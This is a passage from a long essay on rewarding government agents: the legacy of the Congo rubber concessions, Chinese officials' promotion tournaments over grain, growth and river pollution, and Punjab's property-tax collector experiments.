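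### Chiefs, trust and sharing

To find out why the differences lasted, Lowes and Montero surveyed 520 people in Gemena, a town near the border of the Anversoise concession. Colonial administrators founded the town in the 1920s, so nearly everyone's family came from elsewhere, about half from inside the old concessions. Lowes and Montero could therefore compare people who now live under the same local government but whose ancestors lived under different ones.

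Villages inside the old concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to elect their chief and more likely to take him from a particular family. Their chiefs were responsible for fewer services, such as repairing roads and settling disputes. Lowes and Montero suggest that the companies and later colonial officials replaced independent leaders with obedient ones and then treated their families as the rightful rulers. However, in their data on precolonial customs, headmen were nearly always hereditary on both sides of the concession borders. Elections may have spread later outside the old concessions but not inside them, which could still be a result of the rubber years.

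In the survey, people from the old concessions also said that they trusted others more and felt closer to them, and they were more likely to agree that people should share their income. Lowes and Montero had expected to find less trust, since other research had found that the slave trade left people more distrustful. Villagers who could not rely on their chiefs may have learned to rely on one another. Lowes and Montero think this could have helped bad chiefs stay in power, because people who can turn to their neighbours have less need to demand anything from a chief.

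The experiments give this weaker support. When participants could give some of their own money to a stranger, people from the old concessions gave no more than others. In a second game, participants decided how much to take of the money a stranger had earned by tapping dots on a screen, and people from the old concessions took about 5 percentage points more. Lowes and Montero read this as support for redistribution. But participants kept what they took, so the result could equally mean that people from the old concessions had less respect for what others earn.

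Among people whose families had lived in Gemena for two generations or more, the differences in education and income disappeared, but the differences in attitudes remained. This suggests that conditions in the old concession villages keep people poor, and that the attitudes people bring from those villages are not enough to keep them poor.

### Does extraction always ruin a place?

Lowes and Montero expect the same pattern where the product needs little investment and the market favours quick extraction, where outsiders carry out the violence, where the state was weak to begin with, and where people can fall back on close family networks. Wild rubber met the first condition almost perfectly. Villagers needed no training and rivers provided transport, so the companies had no reason to build anything that would remain useful once the vines were gone.

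Like the agents in the Congo, officials in Java under the Dutch Cultivation System, which forced villagers to grow export crops in the nineteenth century, earned a percentage of what the villagers delivered. But Lowes and Montero contrast the two cases because the Java system, which Melissa Dell and Benjamin Olken studied in 2020, required productive investment. Sugar cane, for instance, has to be replanted, and it has to be crushed soon after cutting, which takes mills, transport and a settled workforce. An official who wants more sugar next year has some reason to maintain all of these, and a mill or a road can support other work after the forced labour ends. That would benefit people who live there later, though it would not repay the villagers who were forced to grow the cane.

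Extraction might also leave a local government behind. Under the encomienda, the Spanish crown gave colonists the right to tribute or labour from groups of indigenous people. *Constructive extraction?*, a 2022 paper by Jean-Paul Faguet, Camilo Matajira and Fabio Sánchez-Torres, is about the encomienda's role in Colombia's development. Extraction could be constructive, for example, if colonists settle near the people they exploit and want courts, tax records and roads for themselves. Later residents may be able to use these for better purposes. In the Congo, the kapitas weakened the existing local authorities and put nothing lasting in their place.

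Roads in the old rubber concessions suggest that investment and local government depend on each other. Lowes and Montero found no evidence that the Belgians had built fewer roads inside the old borders than outside, so the networks were probably similar at independence in 1960. The central government then did little to maintain the roads, leaving the work to chiefs and villagers. Today the areas inside have fewer roads and bridges than those outside.

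## Chinese local officials: promotion for grain, growth and clean rivers

Chinese provincial and county leaders draw a salary, and their superiors reward them mainly by promoting them, whereas the rubber companies' European agents earned a commission on what they collected. Beijing has used promotion to pursue grain in the late 1950s, economic growth after the reforms of 1978, and clean rivers since the early 2000s. The districts and the kind of reward stayed much the same while the performance measure changed, so comparing the three periods shows how much the choice of measure matters.

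### How a tournament works

There are fewer senior posts than officials who want them, so promotion works as a tournament. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen published the standard theory in 1981. In a simple version, two officials run neighbouring districts. Output in each district is the official's effort, a, plus a shock that hits both districts, such as a drought, plus his own luck. The official with the higher output wins a promotion worth W. Effort costs ca²/2, and g is how much one more unit of lead raises his chance of winning when the two are level. He works until ca equals Wg, which gives

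a = Wg/c.

The drought lowers both outputs equally and leaves the ranking unchanged, so it does not appear in this formula. A ruler who cannot tell how bad the drought was can still reward effort. If c is 1, W is 4 and g is a quarter, each official's effort is 1, the efficient level in the basic model.

But an official can also get ahead by holding his rival back. Suppose he can lower the other district's output by s, and doing so lowers his own payoff by ks²/2. He will choose s = Wg/k. If k is 2, each official cuts the other district's output from 1 to 0.5. A bigger prize increases effort and sabotage in the same proportion. Neither official will help the other, even when helping takes no effort, because it would lower his own chance of promotion.

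A promotion tournament is worse than an ordinary local reward when districts affect one another. Suppose a factory adds 1 to its own district's output and takes 1.5 from the district downstream. An official rewarded with a share of local output is unaffected by the loss downstream, but in a tournament between the two districts he benefits from it, because his lead grows by 2.5. The effect is weaker with many contestants, since a governor competing with thirty others gains little from hurting one of them, though he still has no reason to help.

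An official can also widen his lead by lying. But if everyone exaggerates by the same amount, the ranking is the same as if everyone had told the truth. The exaggeration does little harm as long as the ruler uses the reports only to rank officials, but it becomes dangerous when he also uses them to decide how much grain to take.

### Regions that a ruler can compare

Ranking officials against each other removes only the shocks they share, so it works best when their districts are alike. In 2000, Eric Maskin, Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu applied this point to planned economies, comparing those that put each industry under its own ministry with those that put each region under its own leader. A bad year for steel may not affect textiles, so comparing the two industries' results is a poor way to judge their ministers. Chinese provinces, however, each contained a broad mix of industries, so a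 national shock affected them in similar ways. Maskin, Qian and Xu found evidence in data on Chinese firms that regions there were easier to compare than industries.

Nikita Khrushchev tried the regional form in the Soviet Union in 1957, when he replaced most of the industrial ministries with about a hundred regional economic councils. His successors brought the ministries back in 1965. Many Soviet regions specialised in a few industries, which made it hard to compare their leaders. In 2011, Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya used the reform to test the theory and found that regions with more varied industry did better under the councils than specialised ones.

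Chinese officials have strong reasons to compete for promotion. *Anticorruption Enforcement and Sale Mechanism Choice in China's Land Market* (2026) cites research finding that officials of the same rank compete "under broadly similar economic conditions", and that most of those who miss promotion in their first term are never promoted again.

### Grain: a contest in harvest reports

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China and raise farm output within a few years. He encouraged provinces, counties and townships to compete over economic results, according to *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016). On 8 June, officials of a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of 2,015 jin per mu, about 15 tonnes per hectare. Three days later the record claim was 2,394 jin, and by late September Qinghai had claimed 8,585.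 Officials in Guangdong claimed 60,437 jin of rice per mu, or about 45 kilograms per square metre. People called these claims "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite.

The exaggeration spread to the provincial totals. All 22 provinces that Fan and colleagues list overstated their 1958 harvests. Jilin overstated least, by 13 percent. Sichuan reported twice its actual harvest, and Shandong about four times.

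These reports determined how much grain the state took. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) explains that the central government told local officials to collect 80 to 90 percent of any surplus. Suppose a village harvests 100 units of grain, needs 75 for food and seed, and must hand over 85 percent of its reported surplus.

| Harvest reported | Surplus reported | Grain the state takes | Grain left in the village |
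|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 21 | 79 |
| 110 | 35 | 30 | 70 |
| 150 | 75 | 64 | 36 |
| 200 | 125 | 106 | None |

An exaggeration of less than 5 percent leaves the village without enough to eat. Procurement did not follow the reports this exactly, and no province delivered more than it grew. But the state took 40 percent more grain in 1959 than in 1957, while output fell by 13 percent. Officials who had announced record harvests could not easily admit that the grain did not exist. Many accused peasants of hiding grain, searched their homes, interrogated heads of households and cut off rations.

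The false figures also affected national plans. The leaders worried about what to do with so much grain, and Mao proposed sowing less. The area under grain shrank from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 116 million in 1959. About 41 million people, a fifth of the farm workforce, left agriculture between 1957 and 1958 as the campaign moved labour into industry. In 1959, as the famine spread, China exported a net 4.16 million tonnes of grain, more than in any other year of the 1950s and 1960s.

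Estimates of the death toll range from 16 million to more than 30 million. Fan and colleagues count more than 10 million deaths in 1960 alone.

### What Beijing knew

Beijing suspected some exaggeration, and in theory a ruler can work out how much his officials will lie and subtract it. Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier for agriculture, tried this in November 1958. After making what he considered a generous allowance for exaggeration, he estimated the harvest at 425 million tonnes, or 375 million at worst. The true figure was about 200 million.

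Fan and colleagues infer who knew about the famine from what each level of government did. The central government decided how much grain left each province. Provincial officials decided how much of the grain they had collected to sell back to hungry villages, and the central government mostly did not see those figures. In 1959, provincial officials were already selling back more grain where the famine was worse, but the central government did not begin to favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961. Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine and hid it.

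Beijing would have behaved the same way if it had known about the deaths and accepted them. Fan and colleagues think it unlikely that it did, because Mao's power rested on the peasants and he reversed most of his policies once he recognised the famine. But Beijing was at least partly to blame for its ignorance. Fan and colleagues mention that when a few local officials reported grain shortages in 1959, Beijing told them to find their own solutions, and some months later they reported that everything was under control.

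Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared offered another explanation in 2015. They argued that villages kept enough food on average to prevent a severe famine, yet more people died where food production per head was higher. They blamed inflexible quotas, which left productive regions owing too much when their harvests fell. Fan and colleagues reply that quotas had been flexible before. After the floods of 1954, Beijing cut procurement in Hubei from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes and sent the province grain from elsewhere. Procurement followed changes in the harvest in every year from 1954 to 1962 except 1959 and 1960. The two explanations seem compatible, since inaccurate reports would also make quotas based on expected output inaccurate.

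Beijing had also lost its independent ways to check the harvest reports, whereas an official at the port could count the survivors on a convict ship himself. The state had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage. The press celebrated the record harvests, and local leaders controlled the statistical offices. Xue Muqiao, a former head of the national statistics bureau, advised provincial offices to report whatever pleased their leaders but to keep the true figures in case Beijing asked for them. When Mao finally had doubts, he asked his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw.

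### Ambition or fear

Officials had reason to hope for promotion and to fear punishment. Mao promoted Ke Qingshi, an enthusiastic supporter, to the Politburo. Pan Fusheng, the cautious leader of Henan, lost his post. In 1959 Mao purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the campaign and its inflated figures.

The best-known study of ambition is unreliable. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen 2011) compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, who had more to gain from promotion. It reported that under alternate members excess procurement was about 3 percent higher and about one more person in every thousand died. In 2023 the American Political Science Review, which had published the article, issued an expression of concern. Its editors warned that possible errors in the indicators and in the description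 of the statistical models make the core findings unreliable. The original data are no longer available.

Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, revisited the question with a different method, comparing leaders ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate members. He found a difference in procurement three times as large as the average difference between the two groups. But China had fewer than thirty provinces, so only a few leaders can have been close to that line. In a 2014 critique of the original study, Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao consider political loyalty as well as career incentives. Ambition is a plausible explanation, but these studies do not establish it.

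The evidence for fear covers many more places. In 1957 and 1958 the party branded nearly half a million people as "rightists", and many of them lost their jobs or went to labour camps. Criticizing grain procurement was one of the main grounds for the label. For 1,389 counties, He and Wu collected the number of victims. They compared a county at the 25th percentile, with 55 victims, to one at the 75th, with 226. The county with more victims was 11 percentage points more likely to be left with less grain per person than a basic ration. Its death rate during the famine was about 8 percent higher, at 28 per thousand a year instead of 26. Officials in counties with more victims also exaggerated their harvests more.

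Zealous local leaders might have purged more people and also taken more grain. He and Wu found no link between the number of victims and the known characteristics of county party secretaries. A separate comparison, based on when Communist forces took each county in the civil war, gave similar results. Their estimate still explains only a small part of the famine, since the normal death rate was 10 to 13 per thousand. Censorship may also have affected the data, which are missing for about a third of counties.

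In the tournament model, W can be winning a promotion or avoiding a labour camp, and the effect on effort and lying is the same. But fear also influences officials who have no hope of promotion, and it silences the people most likely to tell the ruler that his figures are wrong.

### Growth: did it win promotions?

After 1978 the party made economic growth its priority. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou studied the careers of top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995. *Environmental Protection for Bureaucratic Promotion* (Lin, Sun and Zhao, 2018) summarises Li and Zhou's 2005 article as finding that these leaders were promoted or removed mainly for their economic performance relative to others. Many economists have since used this competition for promotion to explain why Chinese officials worked so hard to attract factories and build roads.

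Other researchers have not found the same pattern. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu reported in 2012 that growth did not raise an official's rank in the party, while education, ties to top leaders and his province's revenue collection did. Fubing Su, Ran Tao and their colleagues also disputed the tournament argument that year. Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim combined the two accounts in 2015, finding that growth mainly helped officials who already had connections at the top.

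Growth and connections are hard to separate, because a well-connected governor may receive more investment from Beijing or a more promising province. His province would then grow because he was already in favour. But the effect on behaviour depends most on whether officials believe that results count, and the later evidence from rivers suggests that officials believe this.

The growth figures may be false. Jeremy Wallace found in 2016 that the gap between provinces' reported growth and the lower growth suggested by their electricity use was wider in years when their leaders changed. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning admitted that officials there had falsified fiscal data for several years. If superiors promote officials for reported growth, they partly reward exaggeration. Exaggerated growth figures did far less damage than the harvest reports, since Beijing did not requisition most of the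 reported surplus.

Real spending can also be wasteful when officials do it to impress their superiors. *Anticorruption Enforcement and Sale Mechanism Choice in China's Land Market* describes officials who spent money from land sales on showy projects and timed them to improve their chances of promotion. Some used the money to bribe their superiors.

Short postings make this worse. *Motivating Careerists* (2020) discusses "face innovation", in which local officials introduce reforms for appearances and don't expect the consequences to hurt their careers. It cites a proposal by the political scientist Jessica Teets to link an official's promotion to long-term results, even after he has moved elsewhere. This would give him a reason to plan further ahead without keeping him in one district long enough to build a power base, as Mughal and Ottoman rulers feared. But his successor also affects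 those results, so the longer the party waits, the harder it is to judge the first official by them.

### Rivers: cleaning up the border

In 2000, about 70 percent of China's rivers contained water unsafe to drink. Officials competing over growth had little reason to prevent the pollution, especially where a river was about to leave their province. Kahn, Li and Zhao (2013), in *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders*, cite earlier research that found about 30 percent more water-polluting production in the most downstream county of a province. Beijing discouraged neighbouring provinces from negotiating over the damage, and they usually competed for a favourable ruling from the central government instead.

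Beijing began to set targets for river monitoring stations in 2003 and tightened them in stages. From 2005 it focused on chemical oxygen demand (COD), the amount of oxygen needed to break down the pollution in water. Leaders who missed their targets could face demerits or lose their posts. Beijing also held upstream provinces responsible for pollution that reached their neighbours, so that pollution counted in the upstream officials' own results.

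Kahn and colleagues used readings from 499 stations between 2004 and 2010, 127 of them at provincial borders. In 2005, chemical oxygen demand (COD) averaged 10.5 milligrams per litre at the borders and 7.0 inside the provinces. By 2010 it had fallen by about 4 milligrams per litre more at the borders than elsewhere, enough to close the gap. An upstream leader had good reason to clean the border most thoroughly, because Beijing would blame both provinces for a bad reading there and he could not be sure what his neighbour would do.

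Part of the change came from where new factories opened. Pulp and paper mills produced about 2.5 percent of industrial output but a third of industrial COD. New mills opened farther from the border stations in 2006–2008 than in 2003–2005, while their distance from stations inside the provinces hardly changed.

Petroleum, lead, mercury and phenol are more harmful to health than COD, but Beijing set no targets for them, and they fell no faster at the borders than elsewhere. The published version, *Water Pollution Progress at Borders* (Kahn, Li and Zhao, 2015), reports that concentrations of heavy metals did not decrease. Multitask theory predicts this pattern when a principal rewards one task and ignores another. Still, average petroleum readings across all the stations fell by more than half, even though nobody's promotion depended on them.

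People's health probably improved too. Lin and colleagues compared places already covered by the new reviews with places not yet covered, and found that the reviews reduced the death rate from digestive cancer by 7 percent. The reviews also cut the county growth rate by 6.7 percent, so growth of 10 percent a year would have become about 9.3 percent. They calculated that each life saved cost far more than the usual estimates of what a life is worth.

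### A few kilometres upstream

A river carries pollution downstream, so a monitoring station detects only what enters the water upstream of it. In *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, He, Wang and Zhang (2020) used this fact to test whether officials were trying to clean the river or only to improve the readings. Two similar factories on either side of a station do much the same harm, but only the upstream one can hurt an official's career. The government had placed most of the stations in the 1990s for hydrological reasons, before their readings affected promotions.

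He, Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity*, found that polluting firms just upstream of monitoring stations emitted over 57 percent less COD than firms just downstream. The upstream firms' productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour, capital and other inputs, was over 24 percent lower. They had installed more water-treatment equipment, which costs money but adds nothing to output. They also paid more in pollution fees, although they polluted less. He, Wang and Zhang quote a December 2017 order in which one city government temporarily shut down a list of polluting firms and tied the closure directly to readings at three monitoring stations.

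Three further results connect the gap to promotion. The gap appeared only after 2003, when the readings began to affect careers, and only in polluting industries. It was large only where the city's party secretary was still young enough to be promoted. Under an unwritten rule, city leaders who reach 57 are no longer promoted, and the gap was small and statistically insignificant in cities whose leaders were at or near that age. The last result is better evidence that officials respond to the prospect of promotion than studies of who got promoted, because it compares officials in similar posts who differ in their chances of promotion.

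The gap was also larger at automatic stations, which send their readings straight to Beijing. At manual stations, officials may have found it easier to alter readings than to regulate firms. Lin and colleagues mention reservoirs that released water just before the monthly sampling day to dilute pollution. But they found similar improvements at manual and automatic stations, so cheating cannot explain most of the progress.

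Regulating one side of a station more strictly than the other is expensive as well as unfair. Suppose two identical factories can each remove x units of pollution at a cost of x²/2. Removing one unit at each factory costs 1 in total, while removing both units at the upstream factory costs 2 and leaves the river as a whole no cleaner. He and colleagues estimate that cutting COD by 10 percent lowered a firm's productivity by about 3 percent, and that the reductions between 2000 and 2007 cost China more than 800 billion yuan. The national figure is rough because it extrapolates from firms near the stations to all polluting industry.

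Strict rules in one place can also move pollution elsewhere. Chen, Kahn and colleagues found in *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China* that uneven regulation along the Yangtze pushed polluting activity upstream, where its waste affects more of the river.

### River chiefs and better measures

China's main recent reform makes a named official responsible for each stretch of river. Asia Society's *Water Warriors* reports that this river chief system covered the whole country by the end of 2018 and had more than 300,000 chiefs, from provinces down to townships. The chiefs are the leaders who already run these places, and their superiors assess them on the state of the water.

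*Do River Chiefs Deliver?* (Sun, Chen and Lei, 2026) covers 285 cities between 2013 and 2020 and estimates the system's effect from differences in when provinces adopted it. River chiefs reduced the intensity of industrial wastewater discharge by about 7 percent. The effect was stronger where the province's chief was its party secretary or governor, who has power over the careers of city officials, and in cities that depended less on outside funds. COD and ammonia, the two pollutants that count in the assessments, both fell. Sun and colleagues cite other research in which some cities effectively ignored pollutants outside the assessment, so the reform has not removed the problem that Kahn and colleagues found.

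If Beijing added more pollutants to the list, officials would have less attention for each target. *Contest in Multitasking* (2023) examines Chinese counties' move from being assessed on one task to being assessed on many, and argues that the change may encourage counties to specialise but weaken incentives overall.

Official water quality readings have improved. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reports that the share of surface water with good quality rose from 64.5 percent in 2015 to over 90 percent in 2025. Dialogue Earth's *China's journey from tackling water pollution to restoring ecosystems* also reports that rivers are much cleaner, and attributes most of the remaining poor water quality to fertiliser washing off farmland.

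Some of the improvement in the readings may still be misleading. *Pollution in the Rain* (Zhao and Yuan, 2026) examined daily data from 147 automatic stations between 2014 and 2019. Heavy rain should dilute pollution, and COD did fall after storms at stations with little industry upstream, but it rose at those with many polluting firms upstream. Zhao and Yuan conclude that firms store untreated wastewater on dry days and release it in heavy rain, when the extra water keeps the reading below the level that triggers an inspection. They estimate these discharges at 75,000 tonnes of COD a year, enough to offset 43 percent of the national target for reducing industrial COD in 2016–2020.

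Visits by central inspectors sharply reduced the practice, but it returned to its earlier level within a month after they left. The environment ministry plans to extend monitoring to more than 200 further tributaries and small water bodies by 2030 (Hou 2025, *China to bolster national surface water monitoring network*). That would leave officials fewer unmonitored stretches to neglect, but firms could still wait for rain. Zhao and Yuan recommend measuring the wastewater at each factory's discharge pipe, before it reaches the river.

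## Property tax collectors in Punjab: two experiments with rewards for local revenue

Ships, districts and concessions whose agents were rewarded differently also differed in other ways, so the effect of the reward is hard to isolate. An experiment in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, largely avoided this problem. From 2011 the provincial government used a public lottery to choose which of its property tax collectors would be paid bonuses. *Tax Farming Redux* (Khan, Khwaja and Olken, 2016) compared the areas that won with those that lost. Unlike Ottoman tax farmers, these collectors drew a salary, and most of those who won the lottery also received a share of what they collected above a benchmark.

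### What the collectors decide

The tax department divides the cities of Punjab into circles of 2,000 to 10,000 properties. In each circle, an inspector sets the assessments, a clerk keeps the records and a constable helps in the field. A formula determines the tax from the size of the land and buildings, the neighbourhood, and whether the property is on a main road. How the property is used affects the tax even more, since the tax is ten times as high on a rented home as on an owner-occupied one, and three to six times as high on commercial property as on residential.

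Owners pay at a bank, but the department relies on the circle's staff for every fact that goes into the formula. The registers are handwritten and are not automatically updated from building permits or leases. An inspector can therefore record a rented house as owner-occupied or a shop as a home, or leave a new building off the register.

Khan and colleagues surveyed and measured more than 16,000 properties and compared the results with the official registers. The registers included 84 percent of a random sample, and owners paid about 85 percent of the tax they were billed. Much of the lost revenue came from the official valuations, which averaged 19 percent below the surveyors'. Owners estimated the usual bribe for a property like theirs at about 2,000 rupees ($20) a year, roughly half of what they paid in tax.

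### Three kinds of bonus

The experiment covered all 482 circles and lasted two fiscal years. By the second year, 218 circles with about 550 staff were in one of three bonus schemes.

Under the revenue-only scheme, the team shared 20 to 40 percent of the revenue it collected above a benchmark, with the highest rate in the smallest circles. The inspector took 40 percent of the bonus, and the clerk and the constable took 30 percent each. The benchmark was the circle's average revenue over three earlier years, plus 10 percent in the first year and 20 percent in the second. It was low enough for most teams to pass, so they earned a bonus on almost every extra rupee they collected.

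The "revenue plus" scheme used the same formula but also ranked circles by taxpayer satisfaction and the accuracy of assessments, as measured by an independent survey. Staff in the top third of circles gained about three quarters of a base salary, and those in the bottom third lost the same amount from their bonus, but never from their ordinary pay.

The third scheme, the flexible bonus, started everyone with a fixed supplement. A committee of senior officials then ranked the circles on whatever grounds it could document, and staff gained or lost according to their circle's rank. The committee wrote its own formula, which put 40 percent of the weight on revenue growth and the rest on the tax base, accuracy, satisfaction and a director's opinion.

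The average inspector in each scheme received over 250,000 rupees in the second year, which roughly doubled his pay. These are the results for that year.

| Scheme | Effect on total revenue, in log points | Extra revenue, million rupees | Cost of bonuses, million rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue only | +12.9 | 51–56 | 37 |
| Revenue plus | +9.3 | 41–46 | 36 |
| Flexible bonus | +5.6 (not clearly above zero) | 31–36 | 35 |
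| All three | +9.4 | 125–141 | 108 |

A difference of 9.4 log points is about 10 percent. Over the two years, revenue grew by 28 percent in the control circles and by about 41 percent in the bonus circles. The ranges for extra revenue depend on whether the control group includes 70 circles whose staff received the same reports and meetings as the revenue-only teams but no money. The reports and meetings alone had no clear effect on revenue, so the money probably produced most of the gain.

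The revenue-only scheme earned the government 35 to 51 percent more than it cost. It was still an expensive way to raise money, because most circles would have exceeded the benchmark anyway. Even at the top bonus rate of 40 percent, an extra 51 million rupees would account for only 20 million of the 37 million paid in bonuses. A higher benchmark would have saved money, but a team with no hope of reaching it would have had no reason to try.

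The survey found no decline in accuracy or in the treatment of taxpayers when collectors were paid only for revenue, although multitask theory suggests both would suffer. Taxpayers were slightly happier under revenue plus than under the other two schemes, but that scheme may have made assessments less accurate, and it raised less money. Under the flexible bonus, taxpayers rated the department's service lower than in the control circles. Khan and colleagues take this as tentative evidence for simple formulas that staff can predict. But satisfaction is a questionable measure where bribery is common, because an owner who paid a bribe for a low tax bill may be satisfied.

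### How a bonus raises the bribe

Suppose an owner owes a tax of τ, and the collector knows this but can keep all of it off the books. Let r be the collector's share of the revenue. If the two fail to agree, the owner pays τ and the collector earns a bonus of rτ. If they hide the tax, the owner saves τ and the collector loses rτ, so together they gain (1 − r)τ. The bribe must replace the lost bonus and, if they split the gain equally, also give the collector half of it. It is therefore

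rτ + (1 − r)τ/2 = τ(1 + r)/2.

When a collector and a taxpayer agree on a bribe in place of a 4,000-rupee tax, the treasury receives nothing. Without a bonus, the bribe is 2,000 rupees. A 30 percent bonus raises the bribe to 2,600 rupees and reduces the gain the two can share from 4,000 to 2,800.

So far there is always something to share as long as r is below 1, and no realistic bonus would end the collusion. But cheating has costs. Officials can seal the property of an owner who evades tax, and a collector can go to jail or simply dislike being dishonest. If each rupee of hidden tax costs the owner α and the collector β, their joint gain is (1 − r − α − β)τ. Collusion breaks down when

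r + α + β > 1.

Until then the bribe is τ(1 + r + β − α)/2. The following table shows what happens to three owners who each owe 4,000 rupees, if cheating costs the owner and the collector the same amount.

| Joint cost of hiding one rupee, α + β | Without a bonus | With a 30 percent bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Bribe of 2,000, no tax | Bribe of 2,600, no tax |
| 0.8 | Bribe of 2,000, no tax | Tax of 4,000, no bribe |
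| 1.2 | Tax of 4,000, no bribe | Tax of 4,000, no bribe |

All the extra revenue comes from owners like the one in the middle row, for whom cheating was barely worthwhile. Owners in the top row pay more, but the extra goes to the collector. In a more general version of the model, where cheating gets more costly as the owner and collector hide more, some owners also keep colluding but hide less.

### A few large bills and many larger bribes

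The survey broadly fits this pattern. The typical owner in a bonus circle paid no more tax than one in a control circle, but estimated the usual bribe at 594 rupees (32 percent) more. Bribes also became more frequent. The simple model predicts that the size of the bribe rises by 30 percent if the whole team bargains together over a 30 percent bonus, but the survey estimate is too imprecise for this match to be strong evidence for the model.

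Over the two years, collectors in each bonus circle added or revalued about 83 more properties than those in a control circle. These extra properties were a small share of the circle's total but account for nearly all of the extra revenue. Their owners paid much more tax and did not report the higher bribes. The new valuations were close to the surveyors' own, so the collectors did not overcharge these owners on average.

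Most of the 83 were supposedly new properties, but more than half of the newly assessed properties dated from before 2011, and a third from before 2006. Inspectors in bonus circles did not report working longer hours, and they spent more time in the office and less in the field. Khan and colleagues infer that the inspectors had already known about many of these buildings and had used that knowledge to collect bribes. The bonuses in Punjab seem mostly to have led collectors to disclose information they already had, whereas the basic model treats a bonus as payment for effort.

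The collectors targeted valuable properties. Those they reassessed had taxable values about 67 percent above the average, and many were commercial. Owners with a friend or relative in politics were less likely than others to have their property reassessed in the control circles, but not in the bonus circles. This would mean that the bonus made some well-connected people pay what they owed, but the result is only suggestive because it is one of many comparisons.

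It is unclear whether property owners as a group lost more to collectors than the treasury gained. By the study's rough calculation, the average tax per property rose by about 350 rupees, less than the rise in the going rate for a bribe. But not every owner pays bribes, and the survey asked what bribe people would pay on a similar property, because few would say what they had paid themselves. Khan and colleagues treat bribes as transfers from one person to another, so bribes do not affect their estimate of the social gain. A government that cares who ends up with the money would have to count the bribes against the scheme.

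The collectors' power over owners had limits. In the model, an owner's worst outcome is to pay the tax he owes, so no bribe can exceed that amount. If a collector could credibly threaten to bill him for twice what he owes, the bribe would double by the same calculation. A bonus would make this threat more believable, because the collector would earn a share of the false bill.

Punjab's inspectors seem to have rarely made such threats. The formula made a false bill easier to dispute. In a check of 22 circles, appeals concerned at most 1.5 percent of revenue and were no more common where staff earned bonuses. Many owners also had more influence than the inspector and could have him transferred. Villagers in the Congo rubber concessions had no such defenses against the companies' agents.

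### Better postings for better collectors

Bonuses cost money, and civil service rules often forbid them, but governments already transfer staff between posts. In Punjab, about a third of inspectors change circles every year, often for political reasons. Khan, Khwaja and Olken (2019), in *Making Moves Matter*, tested whether the government could use these transfers as a reward.

From 2013 they randomly assigned inspectors to groups of about ten within the same metropolitan area, so that nobody would have to move house. A lottery then selected some of the groups for the new scheme. At the end of the year, inspectors were ranked by percentage growth in their circle's revenue in half of the selected groups, and by percentage growth in its assessed tax base in the other half. The top-ranked inspector chose his next posting from the group's circles, the second chose from those remaining, and so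 on. An inspector could not gain by misstating his preferences, because he received the circle he preferred among those still available when his turn came.

This is a tournament whose prizes depend on what the inspectors want. An inspector who wants the most popular circle has to come first, but one whose favourite circle appeals to nobody else will get it even if he finishes last, so he has no reason to work harder. At the start, 53 percent of inspectors liked their current circle best, and for them the reward was keeping it rather than losing it to a better performer.

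In the first year, revenue in the selected groups was 4.9 log points above the control groups, having grown 41 percent faster. Groups that joined in the second year gained 9.2 log points, but grew only 30 percent faster because revenue in the control groups was also rising quickly by then. The second-year gain matches the average effect of the earlier bonuses and is about 70 percent of the effect of the revenue-only scheme, and the government paid no bonuses for it.

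Khan and colleagues also used each inspector's stated preferences and his circle's past growth to predict who would respond most. The predictions worked best when the researchers assumed that inspectors could guess how their colleagues would perform but did not know which circles those colleagues wanted. Under other assumptions about what inspectors knew, the predictions were weaker or failed.

A second lottery after one year made it possible to see what happened when the scheme continued. The table compares second-year revenue with revenue in circles whose inspectors never took part.

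| When the circle was in the scheme | Effect on second-year revenue, in log points |
|---|---|
| First year only | +10.9 |
| Second year only | +8.1 |
| Both years | +4.0 |

The first row shows that the gain outlasted the incentive, probably because a property stays on the register once an inspector has added it. The new postings may also have helped, since the best performers tended to choose circles with a larger tax base. The third row is less encouraging because a second year clearly did not double the effect, although the difference between one year and two could be chance.

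There are several possible reasons. After one round, inspectors had seen what their colleagues chose, and some may have realised that they would get the circle they wanted without much effort. Inspectors who had just moved did not yet know which buildings were missing from the register. Others may have been discouraged by having to defend a posting they had just won. Khan and colleagues conclude that a government should use such a scheme every few years rather than every year.

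Inspectors may also value a good posting for the bribes it offers, and Khan and colleagues note that the prospect of future rents can, in principle, strengthen the reward. The circles that top performers preferred had somewhat lower bribes relative to property values, which is mildly reassuring. But the property survey dates from around the start of this experiment, so it cannot show whether competition for postings changed how inspectors treated owners.

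### City chiefs as collectors

Moving an inspector also wastes what he knows about his old circle. A 2022 study by Pablo Balán, Augustin Bergeron, Gabriel Tourek and Jonathan Weigel gives some idea of what such knowledge is worth. In Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the provincial government randomly assigned either city chiefs or state agents to collect property tax in each neighbourhood. Under the chiefs, the share of owners who paid was 3.2 percentage points higher and revenue was 44 percent higher. The chiefs also took more bribes, but this did not reduce people's trust in the government or their willingness to pay tax.

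In some other neighbourhoods, state agents consulted the chief before collecting. The results there suggest that the chiefs' advantage came mainly from knowing which households were likely to pay, and that chiefs were no better than state agents at persuading the households they visited. An outside official could therefore use much of what a chief knew if the chief was willing to share it.

Punjab's inspectors already had this kind of local knowledge and often kept it from the department. In the bribery model, a collector who does not know what an owner owes has little to offer him in return for a bribe. So local knowledge can raise tax revenue or bribes, depending on which pays the collector better.

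### What two years can show

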